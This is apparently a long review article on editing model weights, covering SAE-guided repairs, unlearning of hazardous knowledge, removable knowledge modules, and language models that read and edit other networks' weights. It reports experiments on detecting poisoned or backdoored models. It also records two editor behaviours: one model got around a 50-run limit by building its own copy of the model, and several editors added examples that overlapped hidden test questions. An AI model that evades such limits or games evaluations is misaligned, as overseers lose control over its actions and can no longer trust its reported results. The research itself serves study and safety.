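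Before editing any weights, they subtracted this feature from the activations. The main head's attention to a 0.3 GeV photon fell from 72% to 9%, and the tagger's response fell by 40%. Subtracting a randomly chosen active feature had almost no effect.

An attention head chooses which particles to attend to by computing a key, W_K·h, from each particle's activation h. With u as the feature's direction, scaled to length one, the permanent edit is

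W_K′ = W_K(I − uuᵀ),

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged. The new key is W_K(h − (u·h)u), so the head can no longer use the feature to decide where to attend. The feature remains in the residual stream for other parts of the model to read. This makes the edit narrower than deleting a concept from every matrix that writes it. Each head needed one rank-one change with 511 free parameters, or 1,533 in all, which is about 0.05% of the model.

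On 20,480 held-out jets, the response to soft neutral particles fell to 11% of its original size, and the tagger kept 78% of W jets after the photon. Accuracy on unmodified jets fell by 0.06 percentage points.

The repair also worked on tasks the researchers hadn't used to design it. Before the edit, one soft photon reduced the share of jets kept by the model's nine taggers to between 12% and 61%. After the edit, all nine kept at least 75%. The researchers also trained a new component to estimate a jet's mass from the model's activations. A soft photon shifted its estimate by 10.6 GeV in the original model and 1.1 GeV in the edited one. Fine-tuning the model to remove the fault left a shift of 5.0 GeV, even though it changed 63,240 parameters. This is good evidence that the SAE-guided edit corrected the cause of the fault, not just one output.

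The edit also weakened the model's response to changes that should affect a tagger's output. The researchers altered each jet's angles, momenta and fragmentation pattern, and compared the model's responses before and after editing. The worst affected response fell to 0.78 of its original strength, compared with 0.90 after fine-tuning. Editing the first head alone reduced it to 0.81, perhaps because the deleted direction overlaps with others that the head uses. This loss did not show up in accuracy on unmodified jets. Discarding the too-soft particles before they reached the network would have left only 0.01 of the faulty response, without changing the weights.

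Single neurons were less useful than SAE features for this fault. None accounted for more than 12% of the faulty response, and none fired on most of the soft particles without also firing on ordinary ones. But this was a 3.3-million-parameter physics model, so the result is weak evidence about whether Cammarata is right about the neurons of Qwen3-32B.

The SAE-guided edits became less effective as the model grew. In the table, a remaining response of 1 means no repair. The physical response is the worst affected of the three reactions.

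| OmniLearned version | Heads edited | W jets kept after one photon, before and after the edit | Remaining response | Physical response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 million parameters | 3 | 54% → 78% | 0.11 | 0.78 |
| 60 million | 3 | 28% → 77% | 0.35 | 0.95 |
| 0.4 billion | 4 | 40% → 70% | 0.58 | 0.94 |

Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues found the same kind of feature in the larger models, but more heads read it. In the largest model, no single head accounted for more than 25% of the response, and fine-tuning left only 0.05 of the fault. The larger models could still be repaired, but changing a few heads was no longer enough.

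### Rewriting one component of the weights

SALVE and the physics repair both had to convert a feature of the activations into a change to the weights. A catalogue of weight components, like the one Bushnaq and colleagues made for their 67-million-parameter language model, lets an editor skip that step. Their method, VPD (adversarial parameter decomposition), trains a second network to predict the smallest set of components the model needs to process each text.

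Goodfire's *Paper Summary* describes an edit to one component, which recognises the eyes of emoticons, such as the colon in a sad face. The researchers kept the direction v that the component reads and replaced the direction u that it writes with u′, the vector that the model's final step uses to score the token "o". In matrix form, the edit is

W′ = W + (u′ − u)vᵀ.

After the edit, the model predicted the open mouth of a shocked face wherever it recognised a pair of eyes. The edit required no training and was the first approach the researchers tried. Goodfire reports off-target effects about as low as those of fine-tuning, but acknowledges a performance gap remains.

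The filter that failed in the Stethoscopes study, by Lei and colleagues, would have ruled out an edit like this, which reads one thing and writes another. The emoticon demonstration therefore supports the view that the failure came from the filter rather than from using interpretable units in general. But emoticon eyes are rare and easy to recognise, so an edit that acts only on them has few chances to do harm elsewhere.

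### Removing knowledge with SAE features

Removing a whole subject is harder because it involves many features. In *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to make two Gemma models, each with roughly 2 billion parameters, fail questions about hazardous biology. Changing a single biology feature suppressed some of the answers and had little effect on other subjects. They had to push the feature to a negative value whenever it was active, because setting it to zero didn't work.

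Changing several features at once suppressed more topics, but the side effects were at least as large as those of RMU, an unlearning method based on fine-tuning. The features had to be set to negative values, which may mean that they captured only part of what the model used and that the intervention overrode the rest. These experiments also used steering, so anyone with the original weights could run the model without the intervention.

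### What the successful edits share

The edits that worked had narrow targets with clear tests: one image class, one added photon or one kind of token. The researchers also intervened on the units they found and measured the effect, so they didn't have to rely on a label. In the physics study, they first searched for the responsible heads, then trained SAEs at the locations the search identified. An editor who looks up a feature in a public atlas usually starts without knowing which heads or neurons read it.

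These studies give only partial evidence that the maps improved the edits. The physics study gives the strongest evidence, because editing its chosen feature worked clearly better than editing a random one, and the repair carried over to the new mass estimator better than fine-tuning did. But fine-tuning worked better on the original fault, leaving about half as much of the response as the map-guided edit did. ROME also matched SALVE without using a map.

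The models are also far smaller than those people now deploy. Qwen3-32B is nearly 500 times as large as the language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, and nearly 10,000 times as large as the smallest OmniLearned. The share of the fault remaining after the edit rose from 0.11 to 0.58 as OmniLearned grew, and the largest version had only 0.4 billion parameters. Three sizes of one physics model are too few for reliable extrapolation, but the trend is discouraging.

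### Training with very few connections

One response is to train networks with simpler internals. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small OpenAI transformers on Python code and forced most of their weights to be zero by keeping only the largest weights in each matrix after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained. Each neuron could read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which made the model less likely to spread one concept over many of them.

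The researchers compared sparse and ordinary models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the network as possible while keeping the error below a fixed limit, and what remained was the task's circuit. When the models performed equally well on general training text, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller. Freezing everything outside a circuit at its average activity preserved the behaviour, but removing the few parts inside the circuit severely damaged it.

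The quotation-mark circuit is simple enough to follow by hand. One neuron detects an opening mark, and another has a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text. The parts involved have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. An editor could inspect the other 32 one by one to see what else a change might affect. In a dense model, a single neuron has thousands of connections.

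The researchers also used a circuit to predict a failure. One model counts nested brackets by averaging a signal over all the preceding tokens, so a long list should dilute the signal. Tests confirmed that the model failed to close long nested lists correctly. An editor needs this kind of prediction about untested inputs, although the experiment did not involve a lasting edit.

However, sparse training is very inefficient, and Gao and colleagues think such models are unlikely ever to reach frontier capabilities. They have trouble keeping the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. To help with existing models, they trained sparse models alongside dense ones, with extra layers that translate activations between the two. They describe those results as preliminary.

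### Rehearsing edits during training

Another approach trains an ordinary network to tolerate editing. *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming* (Ropinski and Kranz, 2026) introduces Edit-Ready Training (ERT) for image classifiers. Each training step makes a temporary edit, measures its success and side effects, and adjusts the original weights so that a similar edit would work better.

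One of the rehearsed edits moves a concept, such as one species of bird, from class y to class t by changing two rows of the last weight matrix:

W′ = W + β(e_t − e_y)dᵀ.

The vector e_t selects the row for class t, and e_y the row for class y. The direction d picks out the features that differ most between images of the concept and other images. For an image with feature vector f, the edit adds 2β(d·f) to the score for t relative to the score for y.

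For example, suppose images of the species favour y by 3 points, and d·f is 2 for them. A step of β = 1 shifts the comparison by 4 points, so t now leads by 1. Another species with d·f = 1 receives a shift of 2 points, which changes its class if y had led by less than that. As with the leakage fraction in knowledge editing, the damage depends on overlap, and here training can reduce the overlap before anyone requests an edit. The training loss has three parts:

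loss = ordinary classification error + λ₁·(error on new images of the concept) + λ₂·(change on other images).

Ropinski and Kranz tested the trained networks (ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16) by having language models edit them through weight-space programming, using a few example images and no atlas. The net score is the share of target images the edit got right minus the share of other images it disrupted. Averaged over nine combinations of network and task, ERT raised the net score from 0.63 to 0.74 when GPT-6 Astra made the edits and from 0.60 to 0.72 when Claude Opus 5.5 did.

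ERT helped most where ordinary networks were hard to edit. With ViT-B/16 on Waterbirds, the bird dataset, it raised the score from 0.50 to 0.74 with Astra and from 0.33 to 0.76 with Opus. On four of the nine combinations, ordinary networks were already easy to edit and ERT added little. An older method that rehearses gradient steps averaged 0.71 with Astra and 0.68 with Opus, not significantly different from ERT.

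On Waterbirds with ResNet-18, Opus changed the last layer about five times as much in an ordinary network as in one trained with ERT. Editing still lowered accuracy on the full test sets by 3 to 4 percentage points with every training method, including ERT, so the smaller edits did not make the networks safe to edit. ERT also has to be applied during training, so it can't help someone who downloads a finished model.

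### Keeping dangerous knowledge in removable modules

Modular pretraining decides where a model will store certain knowledge before the model learns it. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, developed one version at AE Studio in collaboration with Anthropic. Their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), adds small MLPs to every layer, one for each subject that a developer might want to remove. If E₁ is the main MLP, called the core, and h its input, the combined output is

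h_out = E₁(h) + m₂·E₂(h) + … + m_N·E_N(h).

Each switch m is either 1 or 0. When the model trains on virology, both the core and the virology module help predict the text. The resulting update always changes the virology module but only sometimes changes the core and the rest of the model. General text always updates the core and occasionally switches on a random module, so the core learns to work with or without it. The developer removes virology by deleting its module.

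Roland and colleagues tested this on a model with 800 million parameters. They trained it on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. They compared it with models trained from scratch on data without the unwanted subjects. After they deleted the module for a subject, GRAM predicted text on that subject about as poorly as a model that had never been trained on it, and it predicted general text about as well as a model trained on everything.

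They report performance as a compute ratio. A ratio of 0.6 means a model predicts text on a subject as well as the ordinary model did after 60% of its training. Removal doesn't bring the ratio to zero, because general language skills help with any text. In a smaller experiment with children's stories, GRAM scored 0.61 on a deleted topic, and a model trained without that topic scored 0.65.

Next they tried to restore the deleted knowledge by fine-tuning on about half a million tokens from each subject. GRAM resisted relearning about as well as the models trained on filtered data. MaxEnt, a method for removing knowledge from an ordinary model after training, lost most of its effect. This fits the LACUNA experiments by Boglioni and colleagues, in which unlearning worked much better when the method was given the true location of the knowledge. GRAM requires no search for that location because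 training creates it.

Adding LoRA modules to a model trained on filtered data worked about as well as GRAM in the main tests. GRAM had a clearer advantage when half the training data lacked subject labels. Its compute ratio on removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both LoRA and filtering. Roland and colleagues suggest that once a module has begun to specialise, it absorbs much of what the model learns from similar unlabelled text.

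A developer could delete the dangerous modules before releasing a model's weights, so that users could not switch them back on. AE Studio (2026) promotes GRAM for this purpose and claims that its model behaved as if it had never learned the removed information, even after simulated attacks. The comparison with filtered models supports part of that claim, but the attacks were small. The 6.9-billion-parameter filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) withstood fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, about 600 times as much text as the attacks on GRAM used. Those filtered models could still use dangerous information from the prompt or a search tool, and deleting a module would not prevent that either.

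Roland and colleagues trained GRAM models at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The larger the model, the further it fell behind an ordinary model of the same size on removed subjects, though larger models still did better on those subjects than smaller ones. The researchers did only one training run at each of the two largest sizes, and they measured how well the models predict text, not whether the models can carry out dangerous tasks. They also did not test whether the separation survives the further training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any production model and isn't sure it ever will.

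Two more projects address some of these limits. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) works with mixture-of-experts models, in which a layer has many alternative MLPs, called experts. Its procedure moves hazardous knowledge into removable experts, deletes them and cleans up what remains. The paper also tests whether the removal lasts through standard post-training.

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) adds removable modules to pretrained models and freezes the original weights. It uses models of up to 8 billion parameters for reinforcement learning and 32 billion for supervised fine-tuning, about the size of many deployed open-weight models. But the modules contain only what the model learns after they are added, so deleting them can't remove anything already in the downloaded weights.

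## Edits made by language models that read another model's weights

In weight-space programming, a language model edits another network's weights directly, without gradient training. Unlike GRAM and Edit-Ready Training, the method needs no preparation during the target model's training, so anyone can try it on a finished model. The editing model usually has no atlas and instead maps only the weights and activations that seem connected to one fault. The physicists who repaired OmniLearned worked in a similar way, tracing its fault to a few attention heads.

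Rikiya Takehi, Jayden Teoh, Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab of MIT introduced the term "weight-space programming" on 2 November 2026 in a blog post, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*. According to *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026), they ran eight experiments in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra read, repaired or wrote networks ranging in size from about 17,000 weights to full language models. The repair of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model from Alibaba, attracted the most attention.

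### The repair of Qwen3.5-0.8B

In its thinking mode, Qwen3.5-0.8B writes out its reasoning before answering. On mathematics problems, it often got stuck repeating the same passages and never reached an answer. Takehi and colleagues allowed it 32,768 tokens per problem, and 93% of its responses to MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, hit that limit.

IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, a Chinese news report, says that Astra had a Python environment that could read and change the weights, practice problems from two training sets, and at most 50 rounds of running the model. Salloum and Ali (2026), in *Tree-Ising*, calculate from the published logs that the rounds took 12.2 hours of GPU time and that the whole session cost about $312.

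Astra found a direction in the residual stream that stayed active while the model repeated itself, and traced it to the MLPs in layers 15 and 19. Astra then rewrote the output vectors of 64 neurons in each layer. Each vector has 1,024 numbers, so the edit covers 2 × 64 × 1,024 = 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the model.

Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, compared the edited file with the original and found that one formula describes the change. With W for the 64 output vectors in a layer, and u for the direction, scaled to length one, the edit is

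W′ = W − 6u(uᵀW).

Subtracting u(uᵀW) once would remove these neurons' contribution along u. Astra subtracted it six times, which reverses their contribution and makes it five times as large, so a neuron that used to add 0.2 along u now adds −1.0. The extra strength may compensate for other neurons that still write along u.

The edit raised accuracy from 7.9% to 48.1% on MATH-500 and from 13.8% to 67.1% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, rose from 21.0% to 62.3%. Only 33.1% of answers to MATH-500 now reach the token limit.

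Syed found that the 64 neurons also wrote along u on answers that finished normally, about two thirds as much as on looping ones. An atlas entry that labelled u "repetition" would omit that reversing u also changes ordinary reasoning. The edit seems to have done little harm in the few tests available. With thinking mode off, the edited model scored 37.2% on MATH-500 and the original 41.0%, a difference that is not statistically significant, and the edited model did slightly better on GSM8K and on a programming test.

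### Removing an obstacle and adding a skill

Takehi and colleagues also asked Astra to improve Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely loops. Its MATH-500 score rose from 6.8% to 7.7% at best. A Russian news article, *Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей* (2026), reports their explanation that Gemma's ordinary mistakes in arithmetic and algebra had no single local cause that a small edit could remove. They concluded that an edit can remove something that blocks an existing ability but may not be able to create one the model lacks.

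One failure on a smaller model from another company is weak evidence for a general rule, since Gemma differs from Qwen in much more than its tendency to loop. A simpler comparison on Qwen supports the first half of the conclusion. The unedited model scored 41.0% with thinking mode off, so a user could have obtained roughly four fifths of the reported gain by changing a setting, and the ability was clearly there before Astra changed anything. The rest of the gain probably comes from longer reasoning, which helps once the model can finish it.

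An editor using an atlas can reasonably be asked to fix a fault with a local cause, because there is something specific to find and change. If a model can't do algebra, the atlas may have no entry for the missing skill, and strengthening any features labelled "algebra" won't supply it.

### How the gain depends on the test settings

Several critics questioned the size of the improvement. One of them, Curtis Pyke, argued that it shrinks sharply under other sampling settings, which control how a program picks each token from the model's probabilities. The original test used a presence penalty, which discourages repetition by lowering the scores of tokens that have already appeared. The comparison was fair because the same penalty applied before and after the edit, but it covered only one set of sampling settings.

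Syed ran the edited file without the penalty and with much smaller token limits. The table lists those results beside the original ones. For all the scores, an answer counts as correct if the last result the model marked as final is right, even if the model never finished its reasoning.

| Token limit | Presence penalty | Unedited model | Astra's edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 4,000 | none | 15.4% | 18.9% |
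| about 8,000 | none | 15.6% | 24.0% |
| 32,768 | 1.5 | 7.9% | 48.1% |

The limit and the penalty both change between the rows, so the table can't separate their effects. But the limit alone has a large effect. With the penalty on, and counting only finished answers, the edited model scored 6.7% within 4,000 tokens, 27.5% within 16,000 and 52.1% within the full 32,768. Its median answer took 23,000 tokens. The edit is real and other people have reproduced it, but it mainly helps users who can allow very long answers.

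### What language models can read from weights

Any claim that Astra understood what it was editing depends partly on how well models like it can read weights. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-day effort at the Alan Turing Institute to repeat some of the MIT experiments. The team calls its findings preliminary because the models it tested also helped write its code, and nobody outside the team has reviewed that code.

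Researchers gave Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of four small game-playing networks as plain text, with no tools. Each model named the right game in 12 of 12 attempts. When the researchers shuffled the weights, both models' accuracy fell to chance, so they had been using the weights rather than guessing.

Most of the information came from the input layer. Each network takes a 10 × 10 board as input, and the language model's prompt identifies which inputs represent the player, moving objects, rewards and obstacles. Every weight in the first layer therefore corresponds to a known square and kind of object. A person can see much the same pattern by plotting the sizes of those weights as a heatmap.

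To test whether the models read anything deeper, Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three new games. In a version of Whac-A-Mole, Astra correctly identified nine holes in a three-by-three grid and named the game. But it wrongly inferred that the player collects a mole by stepping on it, and it mistook the action that hits the mole for one the player avoids. An editor needs to know what the actions do, because changing the wrong one would alter how the network plays without changing the board's layout.

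Astra also wrote working networks in a single reply. Its three networks for the game Breakout scored 514, 550 and 307, in line with the 517 in the original post, and it did equally well on mirrored and upside-down versions that it can't have seen. These networks are programs in another form. Goworek and colleagues had two models translate one of them into Python, and both translations chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions tested. Astra's networks did much worse at recognising handwritten digits, a task that is hard to write down as rules. They averaged 50%, while comparing each image with the average image of each digit gave 82%. Ordinary trained networks are more like the digit classifier than the Breakout player, so a model's skill at writing tidy networks is weak evidence that it can edit messy trained ones.

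The most important reading test for safety involved poisoned language models. Goworek and colleagues trained small models to write gibberish whenever a trigger word appeared, then gave Astra the weights of one clean and one poisoned model. Astra could open the files but not run code. It identified the poisoned model in 10 of 10 attempts when the poisoning had lasted throughout training. When the poisoning came in a short round of extra training at the end, it succeeded in 7 of 10, which is too close to chance to be strong evidence.

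Astra did not find the trigger or describe what the poisoned model would do in any run. In the easier case, it pointed to rare tokens whose input vectors had changed in the poisoned model and took them for the trigger, but these were probably traces of the gibberish. Astra also tried to tell which of two adapters (small sets of added weights) was malicious and which was harmless. It chose correctly in 23 of 32 cases when the malicious adapter made the model lie or run scams, but did no better than chance when the adapter hid a backdoor. If a model can flag a file as suspicious, the file's owner has a good reason not to use it, but repairing the file would require knowing what to remove.

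### Correct arithmetic and wrong labels

In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Nazmus Sakib Ahmed studied why such readings go wrong. He gave Claude Opus 5.5 all the weights of small image classifiers, each with about 125,000 parameters, and asked what the classifiers had been trained on. Opus had no tools and couldn't run the networks.

Opus's arithmetic was often impressive. It worked out from the stored variances that one network had stopped training after only three updates. These variances start at 1, and each update keeps 90% of the old value, so a channel with almost no new variance is left at 0.9³ = 0.729 after three updates. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of ten kinds of small photographs, Opus also found the pattern in the last layer that separates vehicles from animals.

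Ahmed then renumbered the outputs of a CIFAR-10 network without changing how it classified images. Opus found the vehicle group in its new position, but still named the outputs as if they were in their usual order. It labeled the automobile and truck outputs as deer and horse, and misidentified all nine pairs of classes that it interpreted. It also described a network that classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy as a classifier of animal photographs. One of that network's outputs responded to a green feature that was most active on trees, and Opus labeled it "frog".

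The mistake resembles a wrong label in an atlas. Opus had correctly found which feature drove the output, so an editor following its description to suppress "frog" would have changed a real part of the network and damaged its recognition of trees. Ahmed ran most of the tests once and did not test editing. Following 125,000 weights without a calculator may also be too much for any reader. But the renumbering test takes little effort, and it separates what a model read in the weights from what it recalled about a famous dataset.

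Unaided reading of weights becomes less reliable as networks grow. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* cites tests by Liu and Yang in which Astra, without tools, read networks of 353 weights reliably but did worse at 3,457. Qwen3.5-0.8B has more than 200,000 times as many weights as the larger of these networks. Astra repaired that model by using Python and running the model, so the weaknesses of unaided reading don't directly undermine the result, but they do count against the broader claim that language models read weights as they read text. The critic Matthew Honnibal made a similar point about the MIT post, in which only three experiments relied on raw weights alone and every experiment on a language model used Python.

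### WeightBench

Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026), in *WeightBench*, set 42 tasks to measure how well language models can read, repair and write weights. Their score combines four quantities, each between 0 and 1:

score = G · e^(−αD) · (1 − 0.1u) · (1 − 0.1c).

G is the gain on the target. For repairs, it is the improvement as a share of the largest improvement the task allows. D is the collateral damage, measured as the drop in scores on tests of other abilities, such as MMLU. The size of the edit, u, and the computation used, c, are shares of the task's budgets. Marasini and colleagues set α to about 2.23 so that a drop of 0.1 on the other tests reduces the score by 20%.

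Suppose an edit achieves 60% of the possible gain, lowers performance on the other tests by 0.1, and uses half the edit budget and all the computation allowed. Its score is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.41. Because the terms multiply, a harmless edit that produces no gain scores zero.

The formula is useful for comparing editors, but it doesn't set a safety standard. A complete repair that loses 0.3 on the other tests scores 0.8³, or 0.51, before the small deductions for size and computation. An edit that achieves half the gain and causes no damage scores 0.50. Many people would prefer the second edit, and a loss of 0.3 would usually be unacceptable for a model in wide use. Improvements on other tests count as zero damage, so they can't offset losses elsewhere.

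The table gives average scores for four of the five kinds of task. Every editor did badly on the fifth, compressing a model without data.

| Task | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1-sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading weights | 0.671 | 0.656 | 0.744 | 0.928 |
| Repairing networks | 0.300 | 0.381 | 0.404 | 0.571 |
| Recognising impossible edits | 0.491 | 0.500 | 0.492 | 0.260 |
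| Writing networks | 0.369 | 0.569 | 0.829 | 0.863 |

GPT-6.1-sol's repair score covers only nine of the 13 tasks, because it did not attempt the four that involve reasoning loops like Qwen's. Only Opus and Sonnet scored above zero on those four. All the scores are lower bounds, because Marasini and colleagues gave zero to any run that their automatic checks flagged and had not yet reviewed those runs. They did not test Astra.

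Opus averages only 0.404 on repairs. Size and computation together can reduce a valid score by at most 19%, so most of the shortfall must come from failed repairs, damage to other abilities, or runs that scored zero. Marasini and colleagues report that the agents mostly failed to fix a behaviour in a language model without harming its general abilities.

The results on impossible edits may matter even more. In these tasks, the editor had to work out whether a fault was blocking an ability or the model had never learned it, which is the difference between the Qwen and Gemma cases, and refuse to edit if the ability was missing. The three Claude models scored about what guessing would give, and GPT-6.1-sol did worse. An editor that can't recognise an impossible request is likely to keep changing weights in search of a gain that isn't available, and each change risks some harm.

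### Teaching a task with sixteen examples

Skianis and Likas (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, found that such edits work well on one kind of task, the simple kind that a language model can often learn from examples in its prompt (in-context learning). They asked four frontier models to edit the weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B so that it would do the task without examples.

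The six tasks included giving antonyms, naming capitals and doubling numbers. For each task, the editor received 16 solved examples and the exact test format, and could run the model up to 50 times. Without examples in the prompt, the unedited model scored at most about 2% on any task. With 16 examples, it averaged 89.3%.

Edits from finished runs averaged 88.5% to 93.0%, depending on the editor. Four kinds of gradient training on the same examples reached 86.5% to 88.2%, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 changed a median of 8,512 weights, or 0.002% of the model. The editors' averages exclude unfinished runs, which raises some of them. Including those runs lowers Opus 5.5's average from 90.4% to 80.5%, below all four kinds of training.

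The editors also used knowledge that wasn't available to the gradient methods. In about half the runs, the editor added its own examples, and some of these covered nearly all the hidden test questions. When the rules allowed only the 16 examples, Astra's average fell to 81.0%, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon still came close to the gradient methods.

Many of the edits share a design that is easy to read. The editor first measures the task vector, v, which is the shift that examples in the prompt cause in the residual stream. It then rewrites one MLP neuron to add v whenever the incoming stream x matches a direction k. The editor makes the neuron's gate and its up value both read k. If z = k·x measures the match, the neuron adds approximately

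z²v when z is positive, and almost nothing when z is negative.

At z = 1 the model receives the whole task vector. On a text that matches a tenth as well, it receives about 1% of the vector, because the two readings are multiplied. A ROME edit changes only the output matrix, and its leakage is proportional to the match, so a similar text would receive 10%. Multiplying the readings therefore protects unrelated text better. Skianis and Likas found that adding a task vector without such a gate nearly tripled the model's perplexity on ordinary text, while a gated version left it unchanged.

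The direction k responds to the format of the test, in which every question follows the word "Input" and every answer follows the word "Output". Skianis and Likas found that, in edits of this kind that worked, the main neurons were inactive on ordinary text. Their median activation was 6.1 on the task they were written for and 4.0 on the five other tasks. A reader of the editor's notes might label such a neuron "antonyms", but it would also be active on a request for a capital city in the same format.

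This explains why the edits depend so heavily on wording. When the researchers asked the same things in a question-and-answer style, accuracy with Fable's edits fell to 13%. The model still scored 89% with examples in the prompt, and 48% after gradient training of a single rank-one update. The researchers then showed Astra four wordings and told it that its score would be the average over them. That average rose from 32% to 78%, but accuracy on the original wording fell from 93% to 84%, and the typical edit grew to 8.7 million weights. On five wordings that Astra had not seen, it scored only 20.9%, within the range of the fine-tuned models, which suggests that the edits worked mostly for wordings the editor knew would be tested.

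Larger edits were more likely to do general harm. None of the 44 edits that changed fewer than 100,000 weights raised perplexity by more than 5%, compared with 5 of the 14 that changed more than 10 million. But small edits were not always safe. Gemini's edits reduced accuracy on the other five tasks by an average of 13 points, even with examples in the prompt, and two of the edits that interfered this way changed only 4,478 weights. Testing on ordinary text would not have revealed the problem, because the added neurons did not activate on it.

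### Understanding or search

An editor can raise a benchmark score by finding and fixing the cause of a fault, or by trying many changes and keeping the best. Both edits may score equally well, but the one that fixes the cause is easier to trust because it should also work on cases the editor never tried.

Syed shows that the tiny share of weights changed in the Qwen edit isn't evidence of precision. He trained small sets of weights on the model's own correct answers and measured accuracy within about 4,000 tokens. Training 1,398 weights chosen by their gradients raised accuracy from 15.4% to 42.9%, while training the same number of randomly placed weights raised it to 16.3%. Training 139,750 randomly placed weights, about as many as Astra changed, raised it to 43.4%. At that size, training weights almost anywhere in the network can stop many of the loops.

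Salloum and Ali replaced the language model with an optimisation program. The program looks for a direction that separates looping text from productive text, then chooses which weights in a layer to double, halve or reverse so as to weaken that direction without disturbing productive text. On the same two layers, it reached 54.6% on MATH-500 for about $0.90, compared with 51.7% for Astra's edit under the same conditions. But they designed the program after studying Astra's logs, reused its layers and set the strength of the change based on its edit, so the $0.90 does not include the cost of the original discovery. On the larger Qwen3.5-2B, where there was no earlier edit to copy, their method raised accuracy on GSM8K from 21.6% to 69.4%.

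Other comparisons also suggest that fixed procedures can do much of what a language model does when it edits weights. In *Can an LLM Repair a Language Model in Weight Space* (2026), a language model and a script restored three of five deliberately damaged models about equally well. The script did better on the fourth and the language model on the fifth, where the script's results varied widely. *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?* (Yao, 2026) reports that fixed rules scored 83.3% at choosing which kind of edit to apply, against 33.3% for a language model with the same tools. That model had 27 billion parameters and was probably much weaker than Astra.

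Other evidence also suggests that Astra found something specific. Its direction was more active during loops, and reversing it reduced them. When Syed added a half-strength version of his largest trained edit to Astra's, accuracy within 32,768 tokens rose to 62.2%, compared with 52.1% for Astra's edit alone and 46.7% for the half-strength edit alone. Combining them should have helped much less if both only stopped the loops in the same way. The core of Syed's edit acts as a nearly constant push in the first three layers, whereas the effect of Astra's depends on the text. Neel Nanda described the work as ordinary interpretability research that a language model had carried out surprisingly well, which seems a fair description of the Qwen repair.

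One way to test an editor's explanation is to keep only the part of the edit that the explanation covers. Skianis and Likas did this for 47 edits that contained a recognisable structure. In 37, that part alone kept at least 90% of the accuracy. In five others, the added neuron looked correct, but other changes made the edit succeed. Finding a sensible unit in the weights was therefore not enough to show why an edit worked.

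Limiting how often a language model can run the model it is editing doesn't prevent it from searching for edits by trial and error. Gemini 4 Argon got around the 50-run limit by writing its own copy of the model's computation and testing candidate edits on the copy. An edit made with few official runs may therefore still be the result of many trials.

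## What goes wrong when a direction's effects are unknown

An editor who finds an edit by trial and error knows that it raises the target score, but may know nothing else about the direction it uses. One way to learn what unfamiliar directions do is to test them all. Neuron Persona Library's *What Qwen3-8B says it is when one neuron is pushed* describes such a test on Qwen3-8B, an open-weight Alibaba model with 442,368 MLP neurons. The project pushed each neuron separately, once up and once down, and asked the model "Who are you?" each time. It used steering, which left the weights unchanged.

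### Pushing every neuron in Qwen3-8B

Let w be a neuron's output vector and r the typical length of the residual stream at that layer, measured as a median over the prompt's tokens. Each push changed the stream h to

h′ = h ± α·r·(w/‖w‖).

The strength α started at 1.25, which made the added vector a quarter longer than the stream. If the reply was incoherent, the project tried 1.0, 0.75 and then 0.5, and kept the highest strength that gave a coherent reply.

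Without a push, the model replies that it is Qwen, a large language model developed by Alibaba Cloud. With a push, it said it was someone or something other than an AI in 34,220 of 884,736 replies (3.9%). Pushing up neuron 271 in layer 7, for example, produced "I am a smallpox virus." Another 35,074 replies (4.0%) went off topic. The project made 1,891,603 attempts, about a million of which were retries. Each push could be retried at most three times, so at least 38% of the pushes must have given an incoherent reply at full strength.

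Some of this disruption probably has little to do with what each neuron represents. The model rescales the stream to a standard length before each later block reads it. If a push is at right angles to h, the rescaling reduces the original contents to 1/√(1 + α²) of their usual strength, which is 62% when α is 1.25 and 89% when α is 0.5. Even a push along a meaningless direction would therefore weaken everything else in the stream, including whatever makes the model identify itself as Qwen. The direction also matters, because rescaling can't explain why one neuron makes the model identify itself as a virus and another as something else.

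A weight edit to a neuron's output vector takes effect only where the neuron is active, and most edits would change the stream much less than these pushes did. The 3.9% is therefore a poor estimate of how often editing a neuron would change a model's identity. The count is also approximate. Claude Haiku 5.5 sorted the replies into categories, and no human has checked its labels. Under strong pushes, about a third of the replies changed when the project changed only how the prompts were batched. Clear personas were more stable, with 536 of 580 reappearing when Neuron Persona Library reran them in three different batch groupings.

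### What one question leaves out

A neuron that leaves the answer to "Who are you?" unchanged may still affect other answers. Benson's *These neurons control territorial claims* gives 14 examples from Qwen3.5-4B. Pushing one of these neurons up or down changes which country the model names as the owner of a territory, or whether it calls the territory disputed. Benson chose the prompts to make the effect visible, so we can't tell from these examples how common such neurons are.

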